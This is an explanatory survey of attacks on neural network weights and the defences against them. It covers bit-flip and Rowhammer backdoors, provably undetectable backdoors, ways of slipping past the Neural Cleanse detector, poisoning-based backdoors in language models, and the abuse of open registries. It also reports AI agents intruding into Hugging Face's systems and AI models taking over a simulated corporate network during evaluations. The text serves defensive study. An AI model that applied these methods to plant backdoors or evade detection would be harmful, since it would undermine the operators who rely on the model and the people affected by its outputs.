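Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed the Targeted Bit Trojan (*TBT*), a backdoor that an attacker plants in a running model by flipping bits in memory. The attacker knows the network's design and weights and has a small batch of test images (128 for CIFAR-10), but has no training data and took no part in the training.

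The attack first uses gradients to find the neurons feeding the last layer that most influence the chosen class. It then designs a patch of pixels that makes those neurons fire strongly, and retrains only the last-layer weights that connect them to the class, so that images with the patch receive the wrong label and other images keep the right one. The attacker compares the old and new weights in binary to find which bits to flip.

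Flipping 84 of 88 million bits made the patch work on 92% of images, but lowered accuracy on images without it from about 92% to 82%. With 413 flips, accuracy fell only to 89%. The patch covered almost a tenth of the picture, so a person would probably notice it. Rakin and colleagues also found that success rates ranged from 81% to 99% depending on the target class, for the same number of altered weights.

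Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, targets networks that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent and the other 23 give a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.75 has the exponent 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the last 0 makes the exponent 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Weights in the last layer usually lie between −1 and 1, so 1.5 stands out without being large enough to ruin the network. Flipping the exponent's first bit instead would turn 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸. OneFlip therefore targets positive weights whose exponent begins with 0 and contains exactly one other 0, because flipping that second 0 always gives a value between 1 and 2.

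OneFlip chooses a bit to flip and then designs a trigger for it, whereas earlier attacks mostly started with a trigger and searched for bits to match. Suppose the neuron feeding the chosen weight normally has an activation of 0.1, and the flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron now adds 0.15 to the score of the attacker's class instead of 0.075, an increase that rarely changes the classifier's answer. The attacker then uses gradient descent to find a faint pattern that raises the activation to, say, 10, so that the neuron adds 15 when the pattern is on the image.

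Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's design and weights, has some ordinary images (1,024 in the tests) and can run a program on the same machine. The table compares their result with TBT's on CIFAR-10. Both used ResNet-18, but different trained copies of it.

| Attack | Stored format of the weights | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
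| TBT, fewest flips | 8-bit | 84 | 91.93% | 9.6 points |
| TBT, less damage | 8-bit | 413 | 93.23% | 2.8 points |
| OneFlip | 32-bit | 1 | 99.96% | 0.01 points |

OneFlip succeeded 99.6% of the time on average across four image datasets and reduced accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a related attack that needs only one bit flip on networks whose weights are stored in compressed formats such as 8-bit.

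These figures describe the algorithm, and hitting the right bit in a real machine is a separate problem. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier software simulations as often unrealistic about this. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested OneFlip on three memory chips. On one chip, unintended flips reduced the attack's success rate to 66.7% and the network's accuracy to 64.2%.

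### What the flip adds to the trigger

A trigger is an altered input, so it could in principle fool the model without a backdoor. Li and colleagues checked this by testing the trigger and the flip separately. They also tested a universal perturbation designed to push every image into a chosen class, which has the same aim as a trigger but requires no change to the weights.

| Images | Trigger alone | Flip alone | Trigger and flip | Universal perturbation |
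|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% | 44.15% |
| Road signs (43 classes) | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% | 34.38% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% | 56.28% |

The figures for the flip alone are close to those expected with no attack, since about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images already belong to whichever class the attacker picks. These real networks show the same pattern as the toy filter's two-by-two table. The last column shows roughly how much write access helps an attacker who can already alter inputs. One flipped bit raises the success rate of a reusable pattern from between 28% and 56% to more than 99%. The comparison is rough because a stronger evasion attack might have done better, and an attacker who can design a separate change for each image doesn't need a reusable pattern.

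Some backdoor experiments separate the two effects less well. Roy and colleagues designed their own bit-flip backdoor and reported success rates of around 90%, but their trigger already fooled one of the unmodified networks 49% or 62% of the time, depending on how the weights were stored. More than half of the attack's apparent success on that network was therefore ordinary evasion. A backdoor's success rate means little unless the experimenters also report how often the trigger fools a clean model.

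### Backdoors that tests can't find

All these backdoors leave some trace, such as an unusual weight or a neuron that responds to nothing else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor without leaving a detectable trace. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any applicant's file very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. It can sell this service to applicants.

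A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses, both of which assume that the person looking for it has a realistic amount of computing power. It is undetectable by queries if nobody can find it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs, and undetectable by inspection if nobody can find it even with access to all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction for each.

A malicious trainer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from anyone testing the classifier with queries. In a signature scheme, a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. Forging a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible. The trainer adds a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several numbers, as its signature. If the signature is valid,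 the check overrides the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs essentially never contain a valid signature by chance, so a bank testing the classifier would have to forge one to find an input on which the backdoored and clean versions behave differently.

This method works for any classifier. It requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who reads the model's weights and structure might recognise the signature check and learn that there is a backdoor, but they still couldn't use it.

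Hiding a backdoor from inspection is much harder, and the proof covers only some simple networks. One of them classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

In honest training, the lists of numbers g₁ to gₘ are random, and only the w's are learned from data. A malicious trainer instead draws the g's so that, for a secret key k, each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the input changes class.

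The bank can see all the g's, but without k they look random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart from truly random numbers is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already base encryption on these problems being hard. A second version, for a different type of simple network, relies on the assumption that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

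| | Signature check | Disguised random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable by queries | Yes | Yes |
| Undetectable by inspection | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Relies on | One-way functions | Hard lattice problems, or sparse PCA in the second version |
| Can an observer copy the trick? | No, each input needs its own signature | Yes, by adding the same k to other inputs |

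The last row describes a drawback for the attacker. If the bank obtains one applicant's file before and after the change, it can subtract one from the other to get k. The proof also doesn't cover deep networks whose layers are all trained, which includes nearly every modern image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Still, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof rules out any general test that finds every backdoor in every kind of model.

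### Planted and natural weaknesses

In these constructions, backdoors and evasion nearly coincide, because a very slight change to the input is enough to make the deployed model misclassify it. Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences from natural adversarial examples:

- A trainer can plant a backdoor even in a model whose training method would otherwise guarantee that it has no adversarial examples.
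- Anyone may find a natural adversarial example, but a backdoor requires the key.
- A backdoor can enter through the random numbers used in training, even if the customer has checked every other step.
- A backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input. With d features, the change can be about d^ε for a small ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples.

The last point is the weakest in practice because attackers fool ordinary image networks with changes far smaller than the √d figure. That figure comes from a general geometric argument about classifiers.

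A secret key better separates backdoors from evasion attacks, though simple backdoors don't really have one. In the toy filter, the attacker's message x was originally 7/3 ≈ 2.33 from the boundary. Changing the fourth weight to −8 increases the length of the weight vector from 3 to √73 ≈ 8.54, which reduces the distance to about 0.82. The best direction for an evasion attack now points almost entirely along the fourth feature, so a stranger with read access who calculates it will discover "qx7" without the planter's help. Sending the same message is an evasion attack for the stranger and the second half of a backdoor attack for the planter.

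Planted and natural weaknesses differ partly in how they arose, which the model's weights may not reveal. The difference still matters to a defender because a planted weakness shows that somebody had access they shouldn't have had, or that a supplier is dishonest, and whoever planted it may have done other damage. A natural weakness is a reason to make the model more robust, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

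### Looking for backdoors

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, relies on backdoors being easier to exploit than natural weaknesses. For each class, the defender runs a universal evasion attack, searching for the smallest pattern that pushes at least 99% of ordinary images into that class. If the pattern for one class is unusually small, the method flags the model.

An attacker who knows this can use a larger trigger. Hong and colleagues found that with triggers bigger than 12 × 12 pixels on images of handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse flagged at most 10% of their backdoored models, while the triggers still worked more than 98% of the time. With an 8 × 8 trigger, they avoided detection completely by accepting a success rate of 93%. Hiding a 4 × 4 trigger reduced the attack's success by 46%. Neural Cleanse therefore limits what an attacker can do but doesn't guarantee detection.

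Hong and colleagues doubt that a general backdoor detector is possible. They compare the problem to using an automatic tool to find every hidden function in a finished program from a contractor. They think adversarial examples are easier to prevent because an attacker who makes them can change each pixel only a little, while someone who edits a network can change millions of weights by any amount.

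Defenders have better prospects against backdoors planted through poisoned labels, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A backdoored model must contain a test for whether an input carries the trigger. If the attacker installed that test by training on a thousand labelled examples, a defender with a thousand such examples can rebuild it by running the same training. The attacker cannot install a test this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tried two triggers that depended on a secret key in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together for the learnable trigger, but both stayed at chance for the trigger that rested on a hard cryptographic problem.

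The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who edits weights or tampers with random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' result. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which in practice come from deliberate testing or investigating an attack. Rebuilding a known backdoor's test is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor.

*AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) on the most advanced general-purpose models, describes four lines of defence: securing the developer's systems, checking training data, examining finished models and monitoring them in use. It calls all four "significantly underdeveloped".

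### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is unreliable, a defender can assume that every model from an untrusted source has a backdoor and try to remove it. The simplest method is to train the model further on clean data. Hong and colleagues retrained their handcrafted models for five passes through the available data, and the triggers' success rates fell by at most about 11%, compared with up to 16% for poisoned models. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary images and then retrains it, left the handcrafted triggers working at least 81% of the time. The handcrafted backdoors survived pruning better than the poisoned ones on some images and worse on others.

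Retraining is more of an obstacle to an attacker who plans to flip a bit afterwards, because it makes their copy of the weights out of date. After Li and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network, OneFlip's average success rate across its prepared pairs of weights and triggers fell to about 13%, close to chance. The best pair still worked 99.9% of the time, but to find it, the attacker would have to obtain the new weights or try many flips on the live system.

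No amount of retraining is guaranteed to work against a determined trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change at all. (A customer who noticed that further training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.)

They also propose using randomised smoothing, which protects against evasion by averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, to defend against backdoors without having to detect them. Its guarantee makes no assumption about the classifier's internals, so it holds even if the trainer was malicious. A slight change to the input can't change the average much, whether it exploits a natural weakness or a planted one.

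Smoothing protects only against small triggers. With the noise level used in the earlier example, it protected against changes of length up to 0.64. One of the triggers that Hong and colleagues used was a white 4 × 4 square, and turning 16 black pixels white is a change of length 4. Adding enough noise to protect against a change that large would make many ordinary images unreadable. An attacker who knows the noise level can also design a larger trigger, or one with enough redundancy to survive the noise.

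The remaining option is to control how the model is trained. Hong and colleagues and Goldwasser and colleagues both suggest that an outside trainer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs still take far more computation than the training itself. They would also have to cover the random numbers, because a trainer who chooses those freely can plant the cosine network's backdoor while following every other instruction. One way to do this is to have the customer supply the numbers. The proofs help only a customer who already knows what procedure to ask for, so they don't help a bank that hires a company for its expertise and has no agreed procedure to check.

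## How attackers gain write access to weights, and how defenders stop or detect it

A malicious company that trains a model for a customer controls every weight before delivery. Most other attackers must gain write access to a model that somebody else trained, and depending on how they do it, they may be able to change all of the weights or almost none.

### Degrees of write access

The crudest form of write access is the ability to replace a whole file. An attacker who can't read the original can only install a different model and risk someone noticing. If they can also read the file, they can edit it by downloading the original, altering it and uploading the result.

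An attacker who can edit chosen values, in a file or in memory, can make any of the targeted changes described earlier. Flipping bits is a much weaker attack if the hardware limits which ones can flip. The toy filter stores its third weight as 01000000, and flipping the 1 lets the attacker's message x through. But suppose the only bit the attacker can flip in the memory chip is the one worth 8. The stored number then rises from 64 to 72, the weight from 2 to 2.25, and the score of x from 7 to 8.5, which makes the filter slightly more likely to catch the attacker.

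In real networks too, the damage depends more on which bits an attacker flips than on how many. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the sign bits of weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers, making positive weights negative and negative weights positive. For many of the classifiers, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits didn't consistently reduce accuracy, but flipping two well-chosen ones eliminated 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network. The method picks large weights in the early layers, so the attacker has to read the weights but can choose which to change without any data and without running the model.

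An edited weight file survives restarts and can spread to many machines, but it has no effect until a machine loads it. An edit to weights in memory takes effect immediately, but only on one machine, and it disappears when the operator reloads the model.

### Open registries

Many companies ship a model inside a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Servers download these images from a registry. Anyone who can upload to the registry can replace an image with a tampered one, and the next server that downloads it will run the attacker's model, even if the attacker has no access to that server.

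In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but required no password. They judged that 6,259 of these, or 71%, also accepted uploads.

These figures came after 2023, although writers often date them to that year, apparently because MITRE's catalogue of attacks does. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue, dates the case 26 September 2023. On that day the same researchers published a smaller study, de Oliveira and Fiser (2023), in *Exposed Container Registries*, for which they downloaded the contents of 197 open registries. Trend Micro describes the later, larger count as double the number seen in 2023.

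Oliveira and Fiser inferred the 71% figure from how the registries responded to different kinds of web request, without uploading anything. An independent researcher managed to upload harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%, so the inference looks sound.

Most of these registries probably have nothing to do with classifiers, though. Oliveira and Fiser analyzed 3,579 registries more closely and found 480 AI-related images, up from none in 2023, with 1,453 different models inside them. Some belonged to companies that sell face recognition and traffic surveillance to cities. Almost half the models were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs. An ONNX file stores its weights unencrypted and has no built-in way to check that they haven't been changed.

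The researchers demonstrated the whole attack in a mock-up they had built, not on the surveillance companies' systems. They downloaded an image, altered the model inside and uploaded the result. The experiment shows that the attack works when a registry is open and a server runs whatever it downloads without checking it, but the scan can't show how many servers do this.

### Credentials and insiders

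An attacker who obtains the password can get into a registry or model hub that requires one, and developers often leave credentials inside the software they publish. Researchers at Cybernews searched 5,493 public container images and found 48,481 different secrets, including access tokens and private keys, according to Security Affairs' *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub*. That is almost nine per image, though the count doesn't show how many still worked or how many gave write access to a model.

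A thief's access depends on the stolen credential's permissions. A broad Hugging Face write token can give write access to every repository its owner can change, while a fine-grained token can be limited to a single model. After an earlier breach, the company said it planned to retire broad tokens once fine-grained ones could do everything broad ones could, as TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports.

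Intruders can also steal credentials from inside a hub. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained control of the machine, took cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it found its container images and published software clean.

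The intruder was a group of AI agents. According to Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a security software company, the agents were OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model) being tested on hacking with some of their usual refusals reduced.

An employee who maintains a classifier already has write access to its weights, because changing them is part of the job. They can usually edit any value, may be able to approve the new version, and may know which tests the company will run on it. Scans for open registries don't measure this risk, which depends on how many people can change the deployed model on their own. A company can count them by checking its own permissions.

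### Breaking into the network

An attacker who has no credential and finds no open registry can try to break into the company's network. One who gains administrator rights on the server that runs a classifier can edit the weights in the file or in memory and switch off the software that checks them.

Such break-ins used to take skilled people a long time, but with AI they take much less human work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

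Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives more detail. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, for about $429. The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions.
- The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it.
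- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials.

The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer entry points but less to search. The models had no internet access.

The institute tested whether the models could take over a network but didn't test tampering with a classifier. Still, an intruder who controls a server can easily edit a file on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also offers defenders little reassurance, because the model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, although a stronger model did too.

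Galil and colleagues list other ways an attacker can reach stored weights. These include a rootkit (malicious software that hides itself while running with the highest privileges), compromised firmware in a disk or graphics card, and a plugged-in device that can write directly to memory. They cite earlier work for these routes but don't test them.

### Flipping bits without permission to write

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory without permission to write to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the charges in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. A program can therefore change another program's data by repeatedly reading its own memory. Manufacturers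 have added circuits that refresh the neighbours of a row that is read often, but researchers have found access patterns that get around them.

Four experiments show how this affects neural networks. GPUHammer was the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built on that result. Roy and colleagues attacked ordinary computer memory with ROBBIN, and *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended ROBBIN to a GPU that shares its memory with the main processor.

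| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory | To run a program on the same GPU | Weights, at bits the attacker doesn't choose | Much lower accuracy |
| GPUBreach | The same GPU | The same, with error correction switched off | Memory permissions, then library code | Accuracy falls from 57–80% to about 0.1% |
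| ROBBIN | Intel desktop with three DDR4 memory modules, tested separately | To run a program on the same machine, know the weights and have a map of the module's weak cells | Weights | Backdoor works about 90% of the time; accuracy stays above 83% |
| BridgeHammer | Intel desktop processor with a built-in GPU, DDR4 memory | The same as ROBBIN, and to pause the victim's program twice | Weights | Backdoor works 88.9% of the time on average; accuracy averages 86.3% |

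### Why the wanted bits rarely match the available ones

Most designers of bit-flip attacks first work out which bits would help the attack most, then assume they can flip them. Roy and colleagues object that this is rarely possible on a real chip. They cite an estimate that only about 0.05% of memory cells can flip at all. These cells are in different places on every chip, even among chips of the same model, and each tends to flip in only one direction.

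Attackers can improve their odds by influencing where in memory the model sits. Memory is divided into pages of 32,768 bits, and any page-sized piece of the model can occupy any free page. Roy and colleagues mapped about 262,000 pages on each module. If one cell in 2,000 is weak and the weak cells are scattered at random, about 130 of those pages have a weak cell at the position the attacker wants. Perhaps half of these flip in the wrong direction, which would leave about 65 pages to choose from.

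An attacker who needs to flip two chosen bits on the same page will probably find no suitable page, because the expected number is 262,000 divided by 2,000 twice, or about 0.07. The attacker can't make the 84 flips in Rakin and colleagues' backdoor unless almost all of them fall on different pages.

Hammering a page to flip one bit may flip several, because the average page would have about 16 weak cells. These unwanted flips are why OneFlip, the backdoor that needs only one flip, did so badly on some of the chips. On VGG-16, the larger of the two networks in the main tests, they lowered accuracy from 93% to between 53% and 75%, depending on the module.

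ROBBIN reverses the order of work by having the attacker first map which bits flip on the victim's memory module. A search program then tries placing different pieces of the model on memory pages with flippable bits, counts all the resulting flips, wanted or not, and keeps the placements that strengthen the backdoor without reducing accuracy too much. The attack needed between 201 and 434 flips on an 8-bit version of VGG-16, far more than earlier designs aimed for, but the hardware would actually produce these flips.

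The attack worked on all three modules, although the smaller network lost about five points of accuracy. The success rate overstates what the flips contributed, since the trigger alone fooled one of the clean networks about half the time. The attacker must first map the exact module, so the method works better against a service that stays on one machine for a long time than against one that moves around a data centre.

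BridgeHammer, by Wang and colleagues, makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker can pause the victim's program twice while it loads the model, once to move the chosen weights onto weak pages and once to flip the bits. With those pauses, every weight page landed where intended and every expected flip occurred. But on an ordinary Linux system, one program can pause another only if both run under the same user account or the first has administrator rights. An attacker in that position may well have easier ways to change the model. The experiment does show that weights in shared memory are exposed to attacks from the main processor even when only the GPU uses them.

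### From one flipped bit to the whole memory

The attackers in ROBBIN and BridgeHammer flip bits in the weights themselves. Lin and colleagues instead used Rowhammer to flip bits in the tables that record which parts of a GPU's memory each program may use. If a flip changes the right entry in the attacker's own table, that entry points to another table, which the attacker can then rewrite to gain access to anything in the GPU's memory.

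The researchers found 34 flippable bits in the memory they tested, nine of which were suitable for this purpose. Finding a suitable bit took about three hours on average, and the attack then took less than 20 seconds. So the weakest form of write access can lead to one of the strongest, in which an attacker could set any weight on the GPU to any value.

Because integrity checks can easily detect changes to weights, Lin and colleagues instead altered cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks depend on. Removing a single instruction from the copy in GPU memory reduced five ImageNet classifiers to about 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The running time changed by less than 7%. They found the instruction by systematically searching 5,436 candidates, after a thousand random attempts had failed.

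This attack changes neither the weights nor the images, so by the definitions used here it is neither weight tampering nor evasion. Lin and colleagues call it stealthy, but only its cause is hard to detect. An operator would soon notice a classifier that is wrong 999 times in 1,000, but could spend a long time looking for a fault in the model, whose weights are intact.

They also used the compromised GPU to gain full control of the computer, even with the standard protection against rogue devices switched on. The attack is therefore relevant to a single-user workstation if the user runs a malicious program.

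The A6000 is a workstation and cloud card. Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM2 or HBM3 memory used in server GPUs, although NVIDIA has warned that several generations of its products may be affected.

### Limiting who can write

De Oliveira and Fiser recommend least privilege, which means giving each user only the permissions their work requires. A server that runs a classifier only has to read the weights, so its account should have read-only access. A training program has to add new versions, but its account shouldn't be able to overwrite old ones. Requiring a second person to approve each new version also makes it harder for an insider or someone with a single stolen password to introduce altered weights.

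This control closes an open registry completely and makes a stolen token less useful. It does little against an intruder who has gained administrator access, and it doesn't stop Rowhammer, which bypasses write permissions. The precaution against Rowhammer is to keep untrusted programs off the machine, since in all four experiments the attacker had to run a program on the same machine as the victim's.

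### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The defender records the hash of the approved model, and the server recalculates it before loading the weights. If the hashes differ, the server does not start.

Checking a model against a recorded hash works only if the attacker can't change the hash too. Someone who can replace a model in a registry can often replace the hash file stored beside it. If the publisher digitally signs the hash, the attacker can't replace both undetected, provided the server keeps the public key somewhere else. Oliveira and Fiser recommend both signing and checksums for models, and either would have defeated their mock attack if the server had refused unapproved files.

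A valid signature shows which key signed a file, but it doesn't show that the contents are safe. If an intruder breaks into the company's build system and swaps the toy filter's weights just before the system signs them, the signature will be genuine and every server will accept the tampered filter. An attacker can get the same result by stealing the signing key or bribing the employee who holds it. An outside trainer who plants a backdoor before delivery can also validly sign the model as its author.

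Signatures also remain valid on old files, so an attacker could reinstall last year's signed filter, which spammers have since learned to evade. The server therefore has to check that it has the expected version.

If the server hashes a file and then opens it again to load it, an attacker may be able to swap the file in between. The server should load the same bytes that it checked.

Checking the weight file can't detect changes made to the weights after they are loaded into memory. Suppose a bit flip changes the toy filter's third weight from 64 to 0 in memory. The filter now lets x through, but the file on disk still contains 64, so its hash will be correct however often it is checked. Roy and colleagues make the same point about audits that reload a model before examining it, because the auditor gets a clean copy and finds nothing.

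### Checking the weights in use

To catch such a change, the defender has to check the copy in memory. A simple method is to add up the stored numbers. The toy filter stores 64, −32, 64 and −192, which sum to −96. After the flip, the sum is −160, and the mismatch reveals the change.

But an attacker who can edit chosen values can change the weights without changing a plain sum. If they lower the third weight from 64 to 0 and raise the bias from −192 to −128, the sum is still −96. The filter now scores x at −3 and lets it through, while it still classifies the other two messages, z and u, correctly. A cryptographic hash of the memory would detect this edit but would take more computation.

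The check also has to run often. If a filter handles a million messages a day and the defender checks its memory every hour, about 42,000 messages can pass through a tampered filter before the alarm. Hashing a small network takes a fraction of a second, but hashing a 100-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second would take 100 seconds and compete with the classifier for access to memory.

The larger difficulty is deciding where to run the check. An intruder with administrator rights can alter the checking program or feed it a clean copy of the weights. Running the check on separate hardware that the intruder can't control is safer, but that hardware may not be able to read the memory. Even there, the check would have missed Lin and colleagues' change to the arithmetic library unless it also covered the code.

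### Memory that corrects its errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits computed from each block of data, which the computer uses to check for changes when it reads the block. Common designs correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three or more flips in the same block can go undetected, and researchers have used this to attack the main memory of ordinary computers.

Turning on error correction on the A6000 stops the version of GPUBreach that Lin and colleagues demonstrated, though they expect that multi-bit attacks could eventually overcome it. Error correction uses about 6% of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%. Two cloud companies that the researchers checked rented out A6000s with error correction off by default.

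Error correction doesn't protect against an attacker who changes weights through normal write operations. The memory computes new check bits for each value written, so a later check finds no error.

Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights off weak pages. On one of their modules, this brought the small network's accuracy back to 91% and reduced the backdoor's success to what the trigger achieves without any flips. It also makes some of the mapped memory unavailable for weights, from 7% on the best module to 61% on the worst. Galil and colleagues suggest protecting only the small share of sign bits that do the most damage. That would help against their own attack, but the bits that matter most for overall accuracy may not be the ones a targeted attacker wants to flip.

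### Testing with known inputs

A defender can also regularly test the live classifier on inputs whose correct answers are on record, without inspecting the weights directly. This checks the whole system at once, including the weights, the threshold and the library code. It would have exposed the altered cuBLAS almost immediately.

Quieter changes take more tests. If an edit changes the answer for a share p of ordinary inputs, then n randomly chosen tests will reveal it with probability

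1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a 0.09% chance of detecting an attack, which is about the loss of accuracy in Bai and colleagues' attack on one image, a defender needs roughly 3,300 tests for a 95% chance of detection.

Comparing scores instead of labels makes each test far more sensitive. When the toy filter's third weight drops to 0, z and u keep their correct labels, but their scores move by 4 and 2 points, so either message alone is enough to reveal the change. In a real system, harmless rounding differences between machines also shift scores slightly, so the defender has to tolerate small differences, and a very small edit could go undetected.

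The test inputs have to stay secret because Zhao and colleagues' method lets an attacker list inputs whose answers must not change, and anyone who obtains the test set can add it to that list. For some backdoors, such as the one triggered by "qx7", the attacker doesn't need the test set, because these backdoors leave the scores of ordinary messages unchanged. A hash of the weights in memory would still reveal the edit.

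| What the attacker does | Signature check at loading | Hash of weights in memory | Error-correcting memory | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces or edits the stored file | Detects it, unless the attacker can get the new file signed | Detects it if the reference hash comes from the clean file | No effect | Detect it if a test score changes |
| Plants a backdoor before signing | Misses it | Misses it | No effect | Miss it unless a test contains the trigger |
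| Flips a few bits of the weights in memory | Misses it | Detects it at the next check | Usually corrects or detects it | Detect it if a test score changes |
| Edits weights in memory as an administrator | Misses it | Detects it if the attacker can't disable the check | No effect | Detect it if a test score changes |
| Alters library code in memory, as in GPUBreach | Misses it | Misses it | Hinders the first flip | Detect it if a test score changes |

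Oliveira and Fiser also recommend watching a deployed model's ordinary outputs for sudden shifts, such as a jump in the share of mail that the filter passes. This requires few resources and no test set, but it can't identify an individual wrongly delivered message. A shift may also have a harmless cause, such as a holiday.

When a memory check fails, restarting the service from a signed file removes the altered weights, but it also destroys the evidence, because the tampered copy existed only in memory. Saving that copy first lets investigators compare it with the original. A few scattered bit flips would suggest a hardware fault or Rowhammer, while a precise edit to one layer would suggest somebody with much broader access. An attacker who is still on the machine can alter the weights again after the restart.

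## What incidents, surveys and published ratings show

Almost all the attacks on weights described so far took place in laboratories. They show what is possible, but a risk analysis also needs some idea of how often people try each attack and how much harm it does. The evidence on frequency and harm comes from a few criminal cases, tests on working products, surveys of people who run AI systems, and ratings by research institutes. This evidence is much better for evasion than for weight tampering, partly because evasion is easier to notice.

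### How far each technique has got

In September 2025, MITRE began labelling the techniques in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, by the strength of the evidence behind them. Under the definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research and "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack that the defender has agreed to) or on a realistic system. It is "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

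The labels in the table come from MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, in a version whose newest entries date from November 2025.

| Technique | Label |
|---|---|
| Evading a model | Realized |
| Altering an input by hand | Realized |
| Computing an adversarial example from the target's own weights | Demonstrated |
| Searching for one through queries, or transferring one from another model | Demonstrated |
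| Poisoning training data | Realized |
| Poisoning a model, including by editing its weights | Demonstrated |
| Adding a backdoor trigger to an input | Demonstrated |
| Overwriting an image in a container registry | Demonstrated |
| Hiding malware in a model file | Realized |

MITRE gives evasion as a whole its strongest label, but the mathematical methods for it only the middle one. In the incidents MITRE counts as real, attackers changed their inputs by hand. For example, criminals cropped and blurred their phishing pages.

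A single incident is enough for a "realized" label, so the label doesn't measure how often an attack happens. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* category covers both poisoned training and direct edits to the weights, so its label doesn't show how much evidence there is for weight edits alone. The labels may also change quickly, since MITRE now updates the catalogue every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

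### Criminals who fooled a classifier

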